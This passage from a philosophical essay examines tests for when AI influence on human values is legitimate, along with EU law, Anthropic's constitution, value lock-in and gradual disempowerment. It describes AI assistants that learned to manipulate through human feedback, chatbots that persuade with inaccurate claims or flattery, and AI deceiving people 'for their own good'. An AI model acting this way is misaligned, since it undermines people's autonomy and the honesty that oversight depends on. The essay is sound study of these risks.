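Here b is any belief that affects what the person wants, and E is the expected value. Under this rule, the system's expected effect must not be to make such beliefs less accurate. The rule covers only factual error, so it might not protect Elsa. Drugs and group pressure could make her love jazz without giving her any false beliefs.

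Upbringing is the hardest case for process tests. Children don't choose their first values, can't leave home, and can't yet weigh reasons for and against what their parents teach them. Nearly all child-rearing would fail a strict test of self-determination, including the parts that enable children to direct their own lives as adults. *Constructive Alignment* points to a tradition going back to Aristotle that regards shaping desires through habit as a proper aim of moral education. We could relax the test and require only that an upbringing leave the child able to question it later, but then we would have to decide how able the child must be. Ammann says she hasn't yet worked through parenting and education.

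Adults also sometimes have good reason to give up the chance to stop. A man who drinks too much may ask a clinic to keep him in for a month even if he begs to leave. Ammann accepts that her test will rule out some good changes. It would generally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, for example. She thinks abandoning the test would risk much worse.

### Endorsement tests

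Under an endorsement test, a change is legitimate if the person approves of it. Whether she approves often depends on when we ask her. The initial and final objectives that Carroll and colleagues studied are mathematical versions of asking her before and after the change.

Asking beforehand would protect Elsa, but it would also forbid much education. A student who is certain that poetry is pointless would veto the course that could teach him to enjoy it. The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a deeper problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). A woman deciding whether to have a child can't know what being a parent will be like for her until she becomes one, however much research she does, and becoming one may change what she cares about. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

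That amounts to approving the process without approving the result in advance. The philosopher Agnes Callard defends people who do this, arguing that a learner such as Daniel can act reasonably on a partial grasp of something he can't yet fully appreciate. By her argument, the poetry course would be legitimate if the student had some inkling that he was missing something. But Elsa could have gone to her first meeting with the same inkling, so approving the first step can't be enough to make every later change legitimate.

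Asking people afterwards whether they approve has the opposite fault. Elsa now thanks the cult, but the cult produced her gratitude along with her love of jazz. Suppose 95% of people approve after a change of this kind, whether it was harmful or harmless. Then we can't tell from Elsa's approval which kind she went through. Approval is evidence that a change was harmless only if people are less likely to approve after a harmful one, and a sufficiently powerful influence can make them approve either way.

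Approval can be unreliable even when nobody has manipulated anyone. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it has changed, without the person noticing, to fit what is available. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. He suggests that a preference learned from experience of both options should survive when both are available again, whereas an adaptive one tends to reverse. If a lonely man decides after a year of talking to a chatbot that friendship is overrated, we could see whether he still thinks so once he has the chance of a good friend.

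One might instead ask what the person would want if she were better informed. This test works well when her values changed because she learned something. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that values can also change through drift or choice, and the new preferences needn't be better informed than the old ones. Someone also has to decide which information and experiences the imagined person receives, and in what order. For example, a year among monks and a year among stockbrokers might both make her better informed but leave her wanting different things.

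Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), avoids picking a single self and gives weight to a person's past, present and future values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman rates a life of relying on her friends at 8 and a life of relying on an AI at 3. If she changes, her later self will rate the AI life at 9. If she doesn't, her later self will still rate life with her friends at 8. With a weight of w on the later self and 1 − w on the present one,

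value of staying as she is = 8

value of changing = 3(1 − w) + 9w = 3 + 6w

Changing is better only if the weight w is above 0.83. But if the AI won her over so completely that her later self rated the new life at 10, a weight above 0.71 would be enough. The method therefore makes an influence easier to justify the more thoroughly it changes her. We could prevent this by giving less weight to selves created by manipulation, but we would need a process test to identify them. Pettigrew also meant the method to help a person choose for herself, and it doesn't entitle a company to make the calculation for her.

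*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements shift as they give feedback to an AI system. Developers need to know why the judgements shifted before deciding how to handle them. If people are working out what they think, their later answers are the better guide and developers should give them more weight. If the answers merely fluctuate, developers should use methods that are robust to noise.

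### Content tests

Under a content test, a value change is illegitimate if the new values are worse than the old ones. A change can fail this test even if it passes the others. For example, a man might read widely, think hard, become a convinced racist and be pleased with the result. Many people would say his values had become corrupt, however freely he came to hold them.

But whoever applies the test needs a standard, and that standard has its own history. A judge in seventeenth-century Europe would probably have seen tolerance of atheists as a decline. The officials who designed China's politics course presumably believed it improved students' values. If a company or government applied a content test to a whole population, it could block moral progress while sincerely believing it was preventing corruption.

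Nguyen's idea suggests the narrower test of whether a crude measure has replaced a richer value. We don't have to side with liberals or conservatives to regret that a student now cares only about her grades. But simpler values aren't always worse. A man who replaces an elaborate code of family honour with the rule that he must never hurt his sister has simplified his values and greatly improved them.

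### Disclosure tests

Under a disclosure test, a value change is legitimate if the influence behind it would survive being revealed to the person. "Survive" could mean that the influence would still work, or that she would still accept it. In the experiments led by Williams-Ceci, warning people that a writing assistant was biased didn't reduce its effect on their opinions. An influence can keep working after disclosure because people can't resist it, so a useful test has to depend on whether they would accept it.

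Whether a person accepts an influence depends on when we ask, just as it does for endorsement. After the cult has drugged her, Elsa might learn which drugs it used and not mind. It is better to ask whether she would have accepted them before the first dose. People also object to some harmless influences and tolerate some damaging ones. A patient may resent learning that his doctor used a cheerful tone on purpose, while a gambler may know how a slot machine works and keep playing.

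It is also unclear how much a company has to reveal. X published the code for its feed, but few users could tell from the code how the feed might change them. A meaningful disclosure would have to describe the likely effect on the user, which the company may not know.

### What European law and Anthropic's rules say

The European Union's AI Act contains one of the few laws aimed directly at manipulation by AI. Its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The first draft covered only subliminal techniques, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts, and the European Parliament sought to add manipulative and deceptive ones. Article 5(1)(a) now applies when four conditions hold together:

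1. Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

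The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* say that the word "purposefully" doesn't require a human to intend the manipulation. The ban can cover a system that learned to manipulate because human feedback rewarded it, as the assistants trained by Williams and colleagues did. It can also cover influence that a person notices but can't resist. It doesn't cover incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. Nor does it cover lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that the Commission doesn't regard personalised advertising as inherently manipulative.

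The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the Commission wants the prohibitions read narrowly.

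Article 5(1)(a) is thus a process test with a threshold for harm. The main harms the guidelines list are physical, psychological, financial and economic, not changes in values. One of their examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and so risks driving some to suicidal behaviour. An app that left its users content but uninterested in other people would be harder to bring under the ban. Even an automated version of Elsa's cult might fall outside it if the only lasting effect was a love of jazz.

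Anthropic's rules for its assistant cover more kinds of influence but lack the force of law. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. Claude should change people's beliefs and actions only by legitimate means, such as evidence, good arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. The document also gives a disclosure test, under which it is a warning sign of manipulation if Claude wouldn't be comfortable revealing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out.

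Askell and Carlsmith apply an endorsement test to dependence, under which a person's reliance on Claude is acceptable if it is a kind they "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that small nudges could make a whole society's opinions more alike.

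These rules don't require proof of harm, so they can cover changes in values that the European ban would miss. Their weakness is that the assistant has to apply them itself, mid-conversation, by guessing what someone would endorse or resent. If training has made it too eager to please, it may be too quick to assume that the person would approve. The document acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match its ideals.

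### Three cases

The tests give different results for three kinds of influence that researchers have studied. In the first, an AI assistant talks a man out of a conspiracy theory. In the second, a woman who uses an assistant every day comes to prefer its company to other people's. In the third, a feed changes a user's political priorities, though nobody designed it to.

| Test | Conspiracy theory | AI company | Feed |
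|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Passes if the evidence was accurate and he could argue back | Unclear, because she chose to talk but may find it hard to stop | Unclear, because nobody deceived him but he didn't direct the change |
| Approval beforehand | Depends on the question | Often fails | Probably fails |
| Approval afterwards | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Approval if better informed | Passes | Depends on why she changed | Unclear |
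| Content | Passes | Depends on the worth of human company | Depends on the judge's politics |
| Disclosure | Passes if the assistant was open about its aim | Passes if good listening won her over, probably fails if flattery did | Unclear |

The man in the first case would probably have refused an offer to make him stop believing that NASA faked the moon landings, but he might have agreed to see the best evidence on both sides. So even the test of prior approval gives different answers depending on whether we ask about the result or the process. The tests disagree further if the assistant used false claims to lead him to the truth. His beliefs would still have improved and he would still be pleased with the result, but the process would be deceptive and he would have good reason to resent it. This could easily happen, since the chatbots that were best at changing political opinions also made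 many inaccurate claims.

The woman who prefers AI company could have come to that preference in two ways. She may have found that the assistant listened well and revised her expectations, much as Daniel did with jazz. Or it may have agreed with everything she said until her friends seemed harsh by comparison. Trials of ordinary use haven't shown which is more common. A content test would ignore this history, so someone who believes human friendship has special worth would regret both changes, while someone who cares only about comfort might regret neither.

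*Constructive Alignment* suggests that the less certain an assistant is about what someone wants, the more it should protect their ability to shape their own future. Here, nobody knows which of the woman's preferences is the right one, so the assistant would encourage her to keep her friends while it goes on talking to her. If she later decides that she prefers the AI, she will at least have had both options when she chose.

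In the feed case, X may not have set out to manipulate anyone, since the conservative shift among its users may have been a by-product of promoting whatever engaged them. The European ban would probably not apply, because it requires both a manipulative technique and significant harm. A test based on the content of the new opinions would require the judge to take sides in party politics. If X told a user that it had shown him more posts from activists because people react to them, he might dislike the method and still stand by his new opinions.

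For feeds, the most useful part of the process test is probably whether the user can reverse the change. Turning off X's algorithm doesn't seem to be enough to do this. A platform could also show people which accounts they started following because of the algorithm and let them unfollow those accounts all at once.

The only test that all three cases clearly pass is whether the person approves of the change afterwards, and Elsa would pass it too. This test is also the closest to what developers measure when they collect thumbs-up ratings.

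## When changed values would count as a lost future

The cult wronged Elsa, but a civilisation could contain ten thousand such cults and still have a good future. Cults that venerate different things, such as jazz or silence, don't shift the whole population's values in one direction. Members leave, or have children who don't share their devotion. Outsiders can see what is happening and object. Even if everyone on Earth came to adore jazz, that would hardly ruin the world.

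A future could also go wrong through steps that each looked acceptable. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of hospitals where AI systems mark up scans for radiologists. Junior doctors learn to see what the AI sees, senior doctors get out of practice, and the AI learns from doctors who confirm its suggestions. The AI does its job, but fewer people can catch an error that it misses.

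People's moral judgement could weaken in the same way. A couple asks an assistant to settle a quarrel, a school uses one to teach ethics, and a parliament has one summarise the arguments about a new law. Each change may improve on what came before, yet after fifty years few people may have worked through a hard moral question on their own, and we would miss this if we judged each change separately.

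### Losing a future without extinction

Philosophers use "existential catastrophe" for an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term prospects. Extinction is the obvious example. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) adds the unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Such a world might be one that nobody wants, one that a few people impose, or one that most of its inhabitants want. Value corruption could lead to the last kind, where no resistance movement would form because people would be content.

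The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, offers several definitions based on how much value an event destroys. In simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

EV − EV(C) > α × (EV − EV(X))

EV is the expected value of the future as things stand, EV(C) is what it would be if C happened, and EV(X) is what it would be if humanity died out immediately and painlessly. α is the fraction that counts as a large loss, and Greaves considers both 50 and 90 percent reasonable.

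Suppose the future is worth 100 and extinction 0. A change in values that lowered the future's worth to 30 would be a catastrophe if α is 50 percent, but not if it is 90 percent. A change that lowered it to 60 would not be a catastrophe at either threshold, despite destroying 40 points. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against sorting futures into those that are nearly ideal and those that are lost, partly because different groups may divide the future's resources, with some using them well and others badly.

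Greaves also considers a definition that compares the future's prospects at two dates, which suits gradual change better. If every generation lowered the expected value of the future by 5 percent, no single generation would cause a catastrophe, but 14 generations together would lower it by more than half.

People might not know that such a loss had happened. In one of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship takes over the world and its subjects hope to overthrow it, unaware that AI has made it permanent. She is inclined to say that the catastrophe happens at the takeover, not when people discover that it is permanent. If their values had changed too, they might never find out, because people who like the new order have no reason to test whether they could leave it.

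### How values could stop changing

Past generations couldn't permanently set their descendants' values, because they died and their children thought differently. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can, could remove this limit. A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in many places, and use the original to check that later versions had kept its goals. People might also edit their own preferences, and some edits would leave them with no wish to reverse the change. For example, a believer could choose to obey a religious teacher and to go on wanting to obey him.

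Values could also stop changing without a dictator. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually choose some of their children's preferences too. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If so, a generation that designed its successors to share its morals would end that progress without suppressing anyone. The loss could be serious, since most of the narrowing of the gap between East and West German opinion after 2002 came from generational replacement.

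MacAskill adopts a definition of global value lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Under this definition, values can still change within that set, and lock-in doesn't depend on the values of people without power.

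A government can turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one if it holds power for 10 years and uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity."

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could keep values so stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that cities and nations can last for centuries while their values change greatly, and that software decays even though it doesn't age. The stored AGI partly answers this objection because it can still be consulted, unlike a city's founders. But it can only report that its successors have changed, and whoever is in charge by then must still want to change them back.

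### Culture that no longer depends on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that nobody plans. Culture has always depended on people, so an ideology that left its followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out, though many terrible ideas survived. But if AI systems produce most of the culture and do most of the work, even ideas that are ruinous for people could spread.

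Kulveit and colleagues also worry that societies will lack "antibodies" to new harmful ideas, meaning defences like those they have built up against familiar ones. AI companions could make this worse, because people absorb many of their values from those closest to them. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little influence over culture, while in the worse one, culture harms their basic interests. Economic and political pressures could reinforce the process. For example, a company that replaces its staff with AI has a reason to promote the view that this is normal, and voters who accept that view are less likely to stop it.

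*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that the old limit on culture would disappear, but argues that another would remain, because people with money would still choose which films and books to buy even if AI made most of them. People whom AI exploits would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who flourish. It guesses that aligned AI is about ten times less likely to disempower everyone than misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe or a small group is to seize extreme power.

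Copying the people who flourish works only if others can see the harm. They can see it when a compulsive gambler loses his house, but a man who has stopped caring about friendship may seem perfectly happy all his life.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the mechanisms in these scenarios and notes that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. If institutions decayed badly enough, they might also fail to supply the chips and electricity that AI needs.

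### Values in unfamiliar conditions

Values could also fail even if AI systems do exactly what people ask. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, compares human values to a machine learning system, which may work well on familiar inputs but fail on unusual ones or ones designed to fool it. He sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. AI could give people new powers faster than their moral thinking can adjust.

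Dai gives the example of a player who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to have feelings. Shutting the game down might amount to killing them, but leaving it running might waste computing power that could do far more good elsewhere. Neither choice is a safe default, and intuitions formed by dealing with humans and animals may be a poor guide.

A helpful AI could run into such failures by accident. If it searches millions of possibilities for what someone will like most, it may find something she likes only because her judgement fails there. A hostile AI would look for those failures on purpose, and Dai thinks attack is easier than defence. An AI that tries to change someone's values can check whether it has succeeded, but one that tries to protect her has to distinguish manipulation from useful argument, which the tests for individual cases can't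 always do.

One reply is that reflection is more dangerous than instinct. A man may reason his way to a grand theory that killing a whole class of people will bring a golden age, even though he instinctively feels he shouldn't do it. Dai answers that reflection and instinct should each check the other. *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* includes the risks that people will fix their idea of the good too early and that they will use AI to cause an ethical disaster before they reach moral maturity.

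### Whether present values deserve protection

Hanson argues that culture was already drifting badly before AI arrived. In the past, he says, war, famine and disease eliminated many cultures with harmful habits. The world now has fewer distinct cultures and weaker selection among them, while each culture changes faster. He cites birth rates too low to replace the population as a symptom.

If Hanson is right, we should compare AI's effects with a culture in decline, and an AI that slowed cultural change might help. But his standard is whether a culture can sustain itself, and a cruel society can do that for centuries. MacAskill similarly says that higher fertility or faster growth doesn't make a society morally better.

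In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) go further and argue that AI shouldn't preserve the values people now have. They cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. This tolerance is a sensible response to corrupt institutions, but it also helps keep them corrupt. An assistant that matched local preferences would help people arrange bribes and so strengthen the system that made bribes necessary.

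Kazeev and Phan propose that developers train AI to be competent, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Beyond these basic requirements, they say, AI should adapt to people's differing values on questions such as growth versus conservation. They admit that their choice of requirements comes from a particular tradition. They defend it by arguing that people can test an AI's accuracy and competence against facts and outcomes, whereas only opinion can settle what a population prefers.

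The floor leaves many moral questions open. In 1800, when slavery was legal in much of the world, an honest, accurate assistant might have helped a planter balance his accounts, but it would also have contradicted his false claims about the people he enslaved. The floor therefore supports moral improvement mainly by making bad values harder to defend with false claims.

Other sceptics doubt that persuasion is powerful enough to corrupt a civilisation. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to fool and that most mass persuasion fails. Weeks of covert AI persuasion had only a weak effect, which fits his view. This is a good reason to doubt that chatbots could talk a whole population into new values. But an AGI that enforces a constitution doesn't need to persuade anyone, and neither do parents who can choose their children's preferences.

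### Five conditions

Together, these arguments suggest five conditions. A change in values that met all five would probably deprive a civilisation of a good future, but other conditions could take the place of most of them.

| Condition | Who supports it | Could a future be lost without it? |
|---|---|---|
| The change is widespread | Kulveit and colleagues, on culture made by AI | Yes, if a few people hold the power |
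| It runs in a common direction | Tsirtsis and colleagues, on the slant that assistants share | Yes, if people converge from different sides |
| It reinforces itself | Kazeev and Phan, on values and institutions | Yes, if something else makes it last |
| It weakens the means of noticing and undoing it | Trivedi and colleagues, on lost skills | Yes, if those means were already too weak |
| The result is bad by a stated standard | Greaves, on the loss of value | No |

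Finnveden's definition of lock-in explains why the changed values needn't be widely held. In the dictatorship Greaves describes, most subjects may hate the regime, but their values have no effect on what it does. Conversely, a change in values could spread through a population and do little to determine its future if it never reached the people who control its armies, courts and AI systems.

Whether people's values end up in the same place matters more than whether they move in the same direction. Suppose half of a population rates the importance of tradition at 2 out of 10 and the other half at 8. If assistants gradually bring everyone to 5, half the people have moved up and half down. The average has not changed, but nobody is left to argue for either original view.

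A brief change in values can have lasting effects if it comes at the wrong time. For example, AI might stir up enthusiasm for a cause, and a government might write that cause into an AGI-enforced constitution. If the enthusiasm faded two years later, the constitution would still be in force.

Noticing a change and undoing it are separate abilities, and losing either can be enough to make the change last. The dictatorship's subjects may notice the change and still be unable to undo it, while people who could easily reverse a change won't do so if they never see the problem. Ord observes in *The precipice* that truth is only one of the things that help an idea spread, and that rigorous debate makes truth count for more. A change that weakened debate would therefore make later mistakes harder to correct.

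A lost future therefore requires a bad result and some reason to expect it to last. The first four conditions describe how a change in values could become lasting without anyone planning it.

### Three imagined futures

In the first future, most people come to prefer AI company to human company, and the preference lasts. The trials of ordinary use found small shifts in this direction. The change could reinforce itself, because people who spend less time together get less practice at listening and so become worse company. A generation that had never had close friends might not notice what it was missing.

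Even someone who believes human friendship has special worth might not call this an existential catastrophe. If human friendship provides a fifth of what makes life worth living, losing it would remove a fifth of the future's value, well below Greaves's threshold of 50 percent. The loss could be much larger if people also had fewer children. If each generation were three-quarters the size of the last, the population after ten generations would be 6 percent of its original size.

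In the second future, assistants that learn from everyone's preferences bring moral opinion to today's average and keep it there. That would preserve some views that reformers are still trying to change. Kazeev and Phan cite an estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide believe a child needs physical punishment to be brought up properly. Most people reject homosexuality in countries that together have well over two billion adults. Reformers usually start as a small minority, so pulling everyone towards the average would eliminate the minority most likely to discover that the average view was wrong.

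Today's average may well be wrong about something important. Suppose the long-term future depends on ten moral questions, such as whether animals or digital minds have rights, and today's average has an 80 percent chance of being right about each. If those chances are independent, it has only an 11 percent chance of being right about all ten. A mistake about digital minds could be especially harmful if MacAskill is right that most future minds will be AI.

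In the third future, AI helps convince most people that factory farming is gravely wrong, and governments end it everywhere. Like the abolition of slavery, this reform would be widespread, bring people to the same view, and reinforce itself, because few people would defend the farms once nobody made money from them. The first three conditions therefore aren't enough to tell moral progress from disaster.

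The fourth condition helps more. People could go on examining the question after the farms had closed if assistants had given them accurate evidence and the best arguments on both sides. But if assistants had exaggerated the animals' suffering because that was more persuasive, people would have lost some of their ability to check what they were told. Kazeev and Phan warn that an AI trained only to produce good outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good, so they treat honesty as a limit that good results can't override. Even though a lie might end factory farming, an AI that had learned to lie for good causes could also lie for bad ones.

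The verdict on each future depends on the standard.

| Standard | Most people prefer AI company | Moral opinion freezes | Factory farming ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good people's lives feel | Possibly a gain | Bad for those who suffer under today's norms | Little change |
| How good all sentient lives feel | Possibly a gain | A large loss if animals go on suffering | A large gain |
| Agreement with today's average opinion | Probably a loss | No loss | A loss if that opinion accepts such farms |
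| Ability to discover better values | A loss if people can no longer compare | A large loss | A gain if honest argument brought it about |

Anyone who judges by today's average opinion must approve of the freeze. By the same rule, abolition would have counted as corruption in any society where most people accepted slavery. The other standards avoid this problem, but each depends on the answer to a disputed question, such as how much animals matter or whether better values exist to be discovered.

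### Keeping options open

If nobody knows which standard is right, it seems sensible to avoid changes that can't be reversed. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying events that would force civilisation onto one path, and preventing autocracy after AGI arrives. In a simple model where values are either right or worthless, waiting is better than fixing today's values if

(1 − r) × q > p

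Here p is the chance that today's values are right, q is the chance of getting them right after more thought, and r is the chance that someone else locks in bad values in the meantime. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.9, waiting is better as long as r is below a third.

People in power may disagree about those numbers. MacAskill notes that leaving values open can seem reckless, because a fascist regime might take over later. A fascist could use the same argument to protect his regime from democracy. Anyone sure of his own values will set p close to 1, and even a small risk from waiting will then seem too large.

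The formula also leaves out the people who suffer during the wait. In 1800, leaving the question of slavery open meant leaving people enslaved. And a society that could easily bring slavery back would be worse than one that couldn't.

A society can let people debate a practice without allowing the practice itself. The United States banned slavery in its constitution in 1865, but Americans remained free to argue about the ban. A society could similarly make some wrongs very hard to reintroduce while protecting people's ability to criticise its values and change the rest. It would still have to decide which wrongs to treat this way, and it could choose wrongly.

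In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill proposes a long reflection, a safe and stable period in which humanity works out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He admits that society would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger of this, because an authority strong enough to limit competition between countries could also impose its own values on them. Hanson expects values to converge much faster under such an authority than under open competition. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past.

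Several weaker safeguards would carry less of this risk. Rival AI companies, independent courts and schools that teach children to argue without an AI assistant would each preserve some ability to revise values, and no single authority would have to control them all. But they would be slower to stop a harmful change that was already spreading.
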